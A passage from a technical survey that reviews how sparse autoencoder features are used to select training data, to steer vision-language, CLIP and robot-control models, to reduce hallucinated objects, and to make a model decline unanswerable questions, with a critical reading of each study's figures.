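They also tested the scoring methods on single images. They scored each patch of an ImageNet photograph, deleted the patches with the lowest scores, and had the model classify what was left. With a quarter of the patches left, accuracy stayed close to 70% for the cosine score and for two simpler ones, the number of active features and the sum of their activations. All the methods clearly beat deleting patches at random. In a photograph of a dog, the remaining patches showed almost only the dog.

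The co-occurrence score did worse than the others at this size, even though it produced the best training set for LLaVA-NeXT. How well a score finds the important part of a photograph therefore seems to be separate from how well it finds useful training examples, unless the differences between the filters are mostly noise.

A replication would settle much of this, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. It should be feasible, because Lou and colleagues have published five trained SAEs, three of them trained on both images and text. A replication could select the same fraction of Align-Anything with each filter and by taking the longest answers, then train on each selection with several random seeds. This would show whether the gain is larger than chance would produce and whether it needs the cross-modal weights.

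### Later methods for selecting image-text data

Later work uses SAEs to select varied examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce one given answer to each question. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, embed each question, image and answer together and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings, with 131,072 features and 64 active per example. They first divide the dataset into groups of similar questions, using a second, dense autoencoder. Within each group they pick examples one at a time, and each candidate's value is

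gain = average over active features of (zⱼ / maxⱼ) × 1/(nⱼ + 1)

Here maxⱼ is the feature's highest activation anywhere in the dataset, and nⱼ is the number of examples already picked from the group that activate it. Suppose a candidate has two active features, each at half its maximum. None of the examples already picked activate the first feature, and four activate the second. The features' contributions are 0.5 and 0.1, so the gain is 0.3.

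Because this formula takes an average, ten features that contribute 0.1 each give a gain of 0.1, while a single feature that contributes 0.8 gives 0.8. SAE-V ranks these two cases in the opposite order. The formula also favours features that the selected data doesn't have yet, whereas SAE-V could select many near-copies of one high-scoring example.

Sun and colleagues add a quality score between 0 and 1 from another vision-language model. This score probably matters more as a group fills up, because a feature shared by nine selected examples can add at most 0.1 to a new candidate's sum, while the quality scores of two candidates can still differ by as much as 1.

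They tested the method by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10% of Vision-Flan, a collection of visual instructions. The figures are averages over 12 benchmarks and three random seeds, as a percentage of the performance with all the data:

| How they selected the 10% | Performance |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.30 |
| At random within the dense autoencoder's groups | 97.71 |
| By SAE features, without groups | 101.44 |
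| By SAE features, within groups made from the raw embeddings | 101.59 |
| Full method | 102.12 |

Random selection already keeps most of the performance. *CoIDO* (2025), which selects data without an SAE, reports nearly the same figure, 95.1%, for a random 20% of LLaVA's own instruction data. A selection method therefore has only about five points to recover before it matches full training.

The SAE features account for most of the improvement in the table, and their six-point lead over random selection is too large to dismiss easily. The smaller differences are less certain. When Sun and colleagues set the size of the dense autoencoder's code to 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers, performance was 100.66, 98.86, 102.12 and 102.71, respectively. A setting that should matter little changed the result by more than three points, so the 0.7 points that the groups add could be due to chance. On LLaVA-CoT,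 a dataset of reasoning examples, the full method scored 102.82 with 15% of the data, and EL2N, an older method that needs no SAE, scored 102.46.

Two other projects use SAEs to select training data. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) trains a TopK SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and uses its features to tell common properties of a dataset from rare ones, so that a selection can cover both. *H-MSAE* (2026) uses a Matryoshka SAE to select instruction data from conversations, so that the selection covers both broad and detailed concepts. It also limits how far the selection's mix of lengths can depart from that of the full dataset. SAE-V lacks this kind of safeguard against length effects.

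None of these methods selects preference pairs, and the nine baselines that Sun and colleagues tested don't include SAE-V. Selecting for coverage of varied features could still be worth trying on preference data. But DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, rather than from a single answer as in supervised fine-tuning. Two answers that mention the same dog, ball and lawn may cover many features but teach the model almost nothing about which is better. Scoring the features on which the answers differ, as Movva and colleagues do for text, would bring the selection closer to what people were choosing between.

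## Steering a model by changing its features

Researchers steer a model by editing its activations while it runs, which changes its output immediately and leaves its weights unchanged. Selecting training data by features, in contrast, changes a model only through further training. Steering also lets researchers test whether a feature has the effect its name suggests.

### Fixing a feature and adding its direction

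The first of two common operations fixes a feature at a chosen value, which researchers also call clamping. The SAE encodes a token's activation h, the researcher replaces the activation of feature k with a value α, and the decoder rebuilds the token from the edited list. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the result is

h′ = ĥ + (α − zₖ)dₖ

where ĥ is the ordinary reconstruction. Setting α to zero removes the feature.

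The second operation adds the decoder direction to the original activation:

h′ = h + αdₖ

Suppose a token is (3, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3), using two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an activation of 3 each. Fixing the first feature at 5 changes the reconstruction to (5, 3), and adding five times its direction to the original token gives (8, 4). Fixing sets the feature to the same activation on every token, while adding moves every token by the same amount.

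Fixing also changed the second coordinate from 4 to 3, which nobody intended. The imperfect reconstruction had replaced the original activation. Adding back the error, e = h − ĥ, prevents this:

h′ = ĥ + (α − zₖ)dₖ + e = h + (α − zₖ)dₖ

In the example, this gives (5, 4). *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this version, which comes from Templeton and colleagues. With the error restored, the two operations differ only in how far they move each token and are identical wherever the feature was off.

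A study that doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations needs a control run with the SAE in place and no feature edited, because some of the change in the output may come from the reconstruction rather than the edit.

### Inserting and suppressing concepts in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues placed an SAE between CLIP's image encoder and the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They fixed one feature at the same value on every visual token and passed the reconstructed tokens on, without restoring the error. (VISTA's edits, by contrast, changed only the tokens that covered one object.)

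In one demonstration, researchers gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a pencil feature, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became a poem about pencils. Negative values suppressed a feature's concept instead. When the researchers lowered a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

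In a larger test, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word while they fixed one feature at 100. They used CLIP to measure how well the word matched the 16 images that activate the feature most. On a white image, the average similarity over 1,000 features was 0.259 with steering and 0.212 without it. For comparison, ImageNet photographs score 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. The researchers describe the improvement as a relative gain of 22% within this range, but 22% is the increase over the unsteered score, and the improvement is 48% of the range.

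They then compared SAE features with difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it and uses the result as a steering direction. They tested 100 features. To insert a concept, they raised its feature and gave LLaVA ten unrelated requests, such as inventing a new holiday. To suppress one, they lowered its feature and asked for descriptions of images. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers.

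| Task | Criterion | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion | Answer follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion | Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression | Concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression | Unrelated content stays | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression | Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The insertion result is the weaker of the two. Difference-in-means inserted the concept more often and followed the request less often, as stronger steering would. Using difference-in-means at a lower strength might have narrowed the gap. The lead of 6.6 points is also small for a test of 100 features. If each feature worked either on all ten requests or on none, each percentage would have a standard error of about 5 points.

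Excessive steering strength is a less likely explanation for the suppression result. The two methods removed the concept equally often, but difference-in-means did far more damage to other content. The table also implies that difference-in-means failed on both criteria in 30.6% of cases, compared with 6.7% for SAE features. Steering too strongly should at least remove the concept, so some of the difference-in-means directions were probably poor estimates of it.

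The choice of concepts favoured the SAE, though, because each of the 100 concepts was one of its own features. A list written in advance would have included concepts for which the SAE had no direction.

Pach and colleagues also report two limits. First, the golden retriever feature made LLaVA write about dogs of any kind. They suggest that LLaVA may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does, or that its language model may not be perfectly matched to the image encoder. Second, some features detect a concept but have no clear effect on the output.

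Zhang and colleagues also encountered the second limit. When they clamped object features inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model, most of the features had no effect on the model's description of a white image.

### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how common effective features are in CLIP's image encoder. They had CLIP compare each image with 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Then they fixed a feature at a high value on all patches and recorded the change in each word's probability. A feature's steerability is

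S = average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

where p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after steering, and the sum runs over all the words. If steering moves nearly all the probability to one previously unlikely word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, S is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The researchers call a feature steerable if S is above 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues sampled 12,000 features at layer 11 and found that 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these moved essentially all the probability to a single word, as a dragon feature did. In the deeper layers generally, 10–15% of features were steerable. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of the others may work only in combination, or may stand for things that no word in the list describes.

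The share of steerable neurons was similar, but the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons. When a quarter of each were sampled, the neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words and the features to about 550. This is only an 11-fold increase in words, so many features probably lead to the same words.

The score doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would still count as steerable. They also fixed the features at 150, above which nothing more changed. The 11% figure therefore applies to an extreme setting, and features may behave differently at the levels they reach on real photographs.

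### Switching off misleading cues

CLIP sometimes relies on a cue that tends to accompany the right answer but doesn't determine it. Joseph and colleagues tried to remove such cues by setting features to zero. They divided the training images by whether the cue was present and selected the features whose average activation was at least τ higher with the cue. They chose the threshold τ using separate images.

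The task on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, was to classify people as male or female, and the cue was blond hair. Editing layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.78% to 81.11%. The group's reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 photographs, and the gain would be six more correct answers. The same procedure on CLIP's own neurons reached 78.89% at best.

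The second task was to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that often show them against the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61% at the best layer, still far below the 50% from guessing. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on the bird task.

In both tasks, removing a cue's features can help, but the gains are small unless other groups lose accuracy. The best layer also differed between the tasks, and reporting the best of 12 layers somewhat overstates the gains from a layer chosen in advance.

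The results were better for typographic attacks, in which someone misleads CLIP by writing a word such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. To find features for written text, the researchers compared photographs with and without added words, then included other features with similar decoder directions. They turned off 495 of 49,152 features. This lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points and raised it on three sets of attacked photographs:

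| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains an extra token to go before each class name. The SAE beat it on only one of the three sets, by one point, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance depends mainly on combining the two methods. They combine easily because the SAE method edits the image encoder and Defense-Prefix edits the text input.

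All of these experiments used labelled images to find the features. Joseph and colleagues compared their results with those from turning off neurons and random features. Comparing them with results from a difference-in-means direction, computed from the same two groups of images, would have been a harder test, because that method needs the same labels but no SAE.

Steering doesn't always require labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trains an SAE for each dataset and steers CLIP's CLS token using the features most active on each image. With 128 active features, this raised a large CLIP encoder's classification accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than it raised a smaller encoder's.

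### The objection from simpler methods

The best-known case against steering with SAEs comes from text-only models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods at two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features.

The methods that need examples received 144 per concept. Half were answers that another language model had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model being tested.

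Wu and colleagues had a judge model give each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and took their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion gives zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept regardless of the question.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at steering and at detecting concepts in text.

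This contradicts the result of Pach and colleagues on LLaVA, but the two tests define a concept differently. The LLaVA test took the concept from the images that activated the feature most strongly, so the two matched by construction, while AxBench used a short written label. If the label describes what activates a feature but not what the feature does to the output, as with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen, steering with that feature will score badly even if another feature would have worked.

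### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov select features with an output score, which estimates how well a feature steers, instead of relying only on the inputs that activate it. Joseph and colleagues apply a similar idea to CLIP with their steerability measure.

Jørgensen and Hansen combined such a score with better labels, again on text. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They discarded feature-tag pairs with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. On several sites, the features scored about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of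 added weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better. The SAE's match with LoRA is also uncertain, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE was tested on concepts that already had a well-matched feature. The new concepts also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original ones. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAE nearly matched prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. That supports their labels, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have done on the same concepts.

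They also chose the best strength for each feature separately, whereas by their account AxBench used one strength for all features. This difference may explain some of the improvement. Performance fell only modestly without the output score, so selection in this experiment depended mainly on matching features to labelled text. The results therefore don't show that features have to be chosen by their effect.

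*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides evidence against relying on activation statistics to choose features. It studies text-only methods that rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then combine the top 100 or more into one steering direction. Liu, Wang and Zou kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random selections steered better than the original top 100.

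Feature splitting can spread a concept over several features, some of which may rank low even though they steer well. One approach therefore adds features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. On Llama-2-7B, this raised one SAE method's success rate at avoiding toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 67.9% for difference-in-means on the ordinary activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the same change had almost no effect (73.77% to 73.79%). In a task about conflicting knowledge, difference-in-means on Gemma scored 60.3%, slightly above all four SAE methods even after the change.

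With better feature selection, SAEs can match or beat difference-in-means on some text tasks, but not on all. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same selection methods help in multimodal language models.

### SAE steering in robot control models

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own steering method with an SAE baseline on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The goal was to steer the models toward succeeding at a task, such as closing a fridge, rather than toward a named concept.

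For each task, they recorded activations during successful and failed attempts and trained a TopK SAE on them. They averaged each feature's activation over the successes and over the failures, and dropped features that were rarely active or similarly active in both. The decoder then turned the remaining differences into a single direction:

v = Σ (average zₖ in successes − average zₖ in failures) dₖ

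Because the decoder is linear, v would equal the difference-in-means direction if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly and the sum included every feature. The two directions therefore differ only by the discarded features and the reconstruction error. Leaving these out could remove some of the noise in difference-in-means when it is computed from only a handful of attempts.

COAST multiplies the activation by a matrix that preserves directions typical of success and weakens those typical of failure, rather than adding a direction. The table gives the gains in average success rate over the unsteered model, in percentage points. Its last column gives the best of COAST's three versions.

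| Tasks and control model | Difference-in-means | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 4 | 17 | 37 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 0 | 8 | 11 |

(Diffusion Policy is not built on a vision-language model. For MetaWorld, the paper's text gives lower success rates than its table, but similar gains.)

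The SAE did better than difference-in-means in six of the seven settings, which agrees with the LLaVA result. COAST did better than both in all seven. Miao and colleagues attribute this to success and failure differing along several directions, while each baseline uses only one.

The absolute gains of the two baselines are less certain. For each task, the researchers tried four strengths of each baseline on 30 attempts and reported the best result from those same attempts. If the true success rate were 50% and the runs were independent, the best of four settings with no effect would appear to gain about 9 points. The runs shared their starting conditions, which probably makes this effect smaller, but some of the SAE's average gain of 11 points is likely to come from choosing the best result.

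Selection affects the comparison between the baselines less, because each had four tries. But the SAE was tested at strengths up to 2 and difference-in-means only up to 1, although both directions had length 1. COAST had far more settings to search, with up to 240 combinations per task across several layers, while the baselines stayed at one layer. The SAE was used only to add a direction, so these results don't show how well holding features at fixed values would have worked.

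### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison of steering methods should test every method on the same concepts, and the list of concepts should not come from the SAE. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, that should count as a failure, because a user who wanted to steer towards that concept would fail too.

A fair comparison also gives the methods the same information. Difference-in-means requires labelled examples, while an SAE can be trained without any. If labelled examples are available, researchers should also use them to choose the SAE feature, and test candidate features by their effect on the output. If not, they should compare the SAE with another method that works without labels, such as prompting.

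The two methods' edits should be as similar as possible, with the same layer, tokens, number of directions and treatment of the reconstruction error. Using the same α for both is not enough, because a longer vector changes the activations more. Even vectors of the same length can affect the output by different amounts.

For this reason, researchers should tune each method's strength on separate data and report results over a range of strengths. They can then compare two methods' side effects at the same success rate. In the LLaVA insertion test, this would mean lowering the strength of difference-in-means until the concept appeared in 48.7% of answers, as it did with SAE features, then checking how many answers followed the request.

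The comparison should include prompting wherever the model accepts instructions. Prompting may work well for inserting pencils into a poem but less well for making LLaVA ignore a knife in the photograph. Compute also matters, since Miao and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to train an SAE for each task, whereas difference-in-means only requires computing two averages. A general SAE can spread its training compute over thousands of concepts, but a developer who wants to change one behaviour gains nothing from the other features.

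## Reducing hallucinated objects and unsupported answers

A vision-language model hallucinates an object when, for example, it mentions a fork that isn't in the photograph. Preventing such errors tests steering more directly than putting pencils into a poem, because users want the change, standard benchmarks measure it, and researchers have tested many methods without SAEs on the same benchmarks. A related error is answering a question when the evidence is insufficient. Researchers call declining to answer such a question abstention.

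### Two ways to count hallucinated objects

POPE asks yes-or-no questions about 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" It chooses absent objects in three ways: at random, from objects that are common in COCO (the popular set), and from objects that often appear with something in the photograph, such as a fork with a plate (the adversarial set). The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). If "yes" is right for half the questions, a model that always says yes gets an F1 of 66.7, so a score in the 80s is less impressive than it looks.

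CHAIR compares a model's free descriptions with the objects that COCO's annotators marked:

CHAIR_S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Lower CHAIR scores are better. Suppose ten captions mention 50 objects, and three of those captions contain five absent objects between them. CHAIR_S is then 30% (three of ten captions) and CHAIR_I is 10% (five of 50 objects). A model can lower both scores by describing less, and a longer description gives it more chances to make mistakes. *RVSD* (2026) reports that hallucination on CHAIR rises substantially with output length under a decoding method that discards tokens to save compute.

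### Features for faithful and hallucinated words

Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, introduced SSL, which edits the language model's residual stream. They had LLaVA-NeXT-8B caption 4,000 COCO photographs and recorded its layer-25 activations at object words, noting whether each object was in the photograph. This gave them a balanced set of 1,784 activations. Using the SAE that Zhang and colleagues had trained for that layer, they found the feature whose activation frequency was most skewed towards hallucinated words and the one most skewed towards faithful words.

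SSL adds the faithful direction to the visual tokens and subtracts the hallucinatory direction from the answer's tokens as the model generates them:

visual tokens: h′ = h + γ‖h‖d_faithful

answer tokens: h′ = h − γ‖h‖d_hallucinatory

Both directions have length 1 here, so γ sets the size of the edit relative to the token's own vector. Hua and colleagues used γ = 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5, which makes the edit 80% as long as the vector.

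They compared SSL with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and with up to five other decoding methods that need no SAE. The table gives the best score among those other methods.

| Model | CHAIR_S: greedy | Best other | SSL | POPE F1: greedy | Best other | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 | 89.10 | 89.49 | 89.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 | 84.99 | 85.46 | 85.44 |
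| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4 | 45.9 | 38.5 | 85.37 | 85.22 | 85.16 |

SSL had the lowest CHAIR_S on all three models. It barely changed POPE scores, and on InstructBLIP its POPE score was slightly worse than that of greedy decoding, although Hua and colleagues describe the POPE improvement as consistent.

The captions stayed about as long as before, but they may have become vaguer. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4o's detail rating for LLaVA-NeXT's answers fell from 6.03 to 5.27, while its accuracy rating rose only from 6.29 to 6.37. For LLaVA-1.5, the accuracy rating fell from 5.33 to 4.72. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) describes this as a general problem, arguing that existing steering methods reduce hallucination but also alter how the model generates text.

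The results on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are harder to explain than those on LLaVA-NeXT, because their language models were trained separately and a direction in one model's residual stream need not have the same meaning in another's. In LLaVA-1.5, SSL also acts at layer 31 of 32, where visual tokens have almost no later layers through which to influence the answer. Hua and colleagues nonetheless take the results as evidence that the two directions generalise. Reversing the edits increased hallucination on all three models, so their sign matters. Testing random directions of the same length, with both signs, would show whether these particular features matter too.

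Park, Yoo, Mok and Yoon presented a related method, SAVE, at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026. According to *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026), SAVE reduces object hallucination by steering with features linked to visual processing. SSL's features, by contrast, separate correct object words from incorrect ones. Strengthening visual processing should help most when a model underuses the image and relies on word patterns learned in training, but it may do little when the image encoder has confused one object with another.

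### Comparing a photograph with a noisy copy

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, edited the image encoder instead. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 features on the encoder's output. Ten features were among the 20 most active on every image and seemed to represent general textures or colours. The researchers called these ten always-on and the others image-specific.

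Their method, Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS), encodes each photograph twice, once with added noise, and exaggerates the difference:

z′ = z + λ(z − z_noisy)

With λ = 1, the best value tested, a strawberry feature that falls from 3 to 1 under noise rises to 5. A feature that is off in the clean photograph but reaches 1 under noise goes to −1. Always-on features keep their original values. Unlike SSL, which needs labelled examples to find its two features, CNS chooses features separately for each image and needs no labels.

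Lyu and colleagues argue that hallucinations arise mainly when something disrupts image-specific features or activates the wrong ones. When they set the image-specific features to zero, accuracy on POPE's random set fell from 84.6% to 63.1%. Zeroing always-on features, or random features outside the top 20, made little difference. But deleting the features that describe an image would harm answers about it regardless of what causes ordinary hallucinations. The random control is also weak, because the SAE keeps only about 20 features active, so most features outside the top 20 are already zero.

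CNS raised POPE accuracy by 2.3 to 3.5 points for all five models on all three question sets. The models used sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. On LLaVA-1.5, the average F1 over the three sets rose from 81.86 to 84.99. In tests by Hua and colleagues, the same model scored 84.99 without steering when it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The two setups may differ in other ways, but switching from sampling to greedy decoding might achieve the whole gain.

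On CHAIR, Lyu and colleagues compared CNS with many methods that don't use an SAE. These are some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.1 | 16.4 |
| VCD | 53.4 | 15.8 |
| OPERA | 51.6 | 14.2 |
| CNS | 51.2 | 14.8 |
| ONLY | 49.8 | 14.3 |
| VAR | 49.6 | 14.1 |
| VAR and CNS | 48.2 | 12.6 |

Four existing decoding methods had a lower CHAIR_S than CNS on this model, although Lyu and colleagues claim that CNS consistently outperforms such methods. The evidence for adding CNS to other methods is more convincing, since it improved every method they combined it with. It also adds only 14% to the time per answer, while VCD doubles the time and OPERA multiplies it by seven.

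CNS seems to reduce hallucinations without making descriptions less complete. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of annotated objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 34.7%.

Steering against hallucination doesn't require an SAE either. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a projection to isolate a direction for visual information and add it back only at the depth where the model suppresses it. They report object hallucination rates about 19% lower than state-of-the-art baselines. SSL's CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 was 7% below that of its best competitor, but these percentages don't rank the two methods because the baselines differ.

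### When the image contradicts what the model expects

A model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked whether such a model fails to detect the blue or detects it and then overrides it. They tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects with altered colours. A linear classifier could identify the visual attribute from activations a tenth of the way through each language model. The classifier was about as confident when the model went on to give the expected colour as when it gave the real one.

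The information had therefore reached the language model in both cases, and the error arose later. Lyu and colleagues instead attribute errors to features in the image encoder. Both explanations could be right about different errors, since Lyu and colleagues studied noisy images and objects that are easy to confuse, while a blue banana is easy to see but unexpected.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then compared two ways of steering all tokens in an early layer. One adds a difference-in-means direction, computed from pictures with altered and normal colours. The other uses an SAE to raise the 50 features most associated with altered pictures and lower the 50 most associated with normal ones, while keeping the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They used 200 pictures to find the directions and 293 to test them.

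| Model | Accuracy before | Difference-in-means: gain | Fixed, broken | SAE: gain | Fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 1.4 | 6, 2 | 2.0 | 6, 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 3.4 | 16, 6 | 3.8 | 14, 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 3.4 | 11, 1 | 2.0 | 8, 2 |

Across all three models, difference-in-means fixed 33 wrong answers and broke 9 correct ones, while the SAE fixed 28 and broke 5. The net gains of 24 and 23 answers are practically equal. The SAE broke fewer answers, but the numbers are too small to establish an advantage. Both methods also look better because the table shows the best of several layers.

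Steering towards features of altered pictures could simply make a model favour unusual colours. The steering test included only altered pictures, so it doesn't show whether a steered model still calls a yellow banana yellow.

### Declining to answer

Hasanov and colleagues apply SAE features to abstention. Their method, Dr. No, uses LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B and the SAEs released with *Line of Sight*, which have 32,768 features each. To find features, they took 5,000 answerable questions from GQA and constructed 20,000 unanswerable ones by swapping in a different image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right answer from the options. Every question included an "Unanswerable" option.

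They kept only the questions that LLaVA handled correctly without steering. At the last token of the prompt, they looked for features that were more active before correct abstentions than before correct answers, and for features with the opposite pattern. Dr. No uses the top three of each kind. With decoder directions a₁ to a₃ for abstaining and c₁ to c₃ for answering, all scaled to length 1, it changes every token in the prompt:

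h′ = h + gα(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

The gate g depends on how active the abstention features already are. It is about 0.88 at their average activation before a correct abstention and 0.12 at their average activation before a correct answer. Dr. No thus mainly strengthens an existing tendency to abstain and helps little with unanswerable questions that don't activate the features. It adds about 1% to the running time.

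Hasanov and colleagues used two benchmarks, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. UNK-VQA alters images or questions so that the image no longer supports an answer. On this benchmark, they report separate accuracies for answerable and unanswerable questions, and the harmonic mean of the two. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, in which the right option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. Its dual accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

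The table includes a prompt instructing the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, and a rule that rejects answers with a low log-probability. It also includes two methods that don't use SAE features. Logit bias adds a fixed amount to the abstention option's score just before the model chooses. Dense steering applies the same steering formula to the raw residual stream.

| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD dual: right option missing | Options don't fit | Question doesn't fit | Average |
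|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 38.4 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Log-probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 48.1 |
| Logit bias | 31.2 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| Dense steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 40.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
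| Dr. No and prompt | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

Dr. No has the best harmonic mean on UNK-VQA, ahead of the best uncertainty-based method at 37.3. But all the scores are low. Without steering, LLaVA answers only 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

On MM-UPD, Dr. No alone does worse on average than the abstention prompt or the log-probability rule. Adding the prompt raises its score to 49.2, but the 95% confidence interval (46.5 to 51.5) overlaps with that of the log-probability rule (45.8 to 50.4). On UNK-VQA, however, the same prompt makes the model abstain on nearly every question.

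Dr. No is weakest when the right option is missing, scoring 30.2, which is 11 points below the log-probability rule. Hasanov and colleagues explain that the image and question still fit together in these cases, so the model has to check each option instead of noticing a mismatch. Their selection of examples may also contribute. They removed the right answer in a quarter of the unanswerable questions, but kept only those on which LLaVA already abstained. If LLaVA rarely abstained when the right option was missing, such questions would have had little influence on the choice of features.

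### Whether abstention needs a dictionary

The comparison with logit bias and dense steering shows how much the SAE contributes. Hasanov and colleagues chose one setting per method on separate data, but they also report test results over a range of strengths. On UNK-VQA, some settings of the three methods are almost indistinguishable:

| Method and strength | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
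|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias, 2 | 29.4 | 53.8 | 38.0 |
| Dr. No, 7 | 29.5 | 54.4 | 38.2 |
| Dense steering, 3 | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Dr. No, 3 | 33.4 | 44.8 | 38.3 |

Dr. No has a clearer advantage in between. At a strength of 5, it answers 31.5% of answerable and 50.3% of unanswerable questions correctly. Dense steering reaches 50.6% on unanswerable questions, but falls to 27.5% on answerable ones. However, Dr. No's best harmonic mean is only 0.5 points higher than dense steering's and 0.7 points higher than logit bias's. The bootstrap interval for Dr. No's score runs from 38.0 to 39.5.

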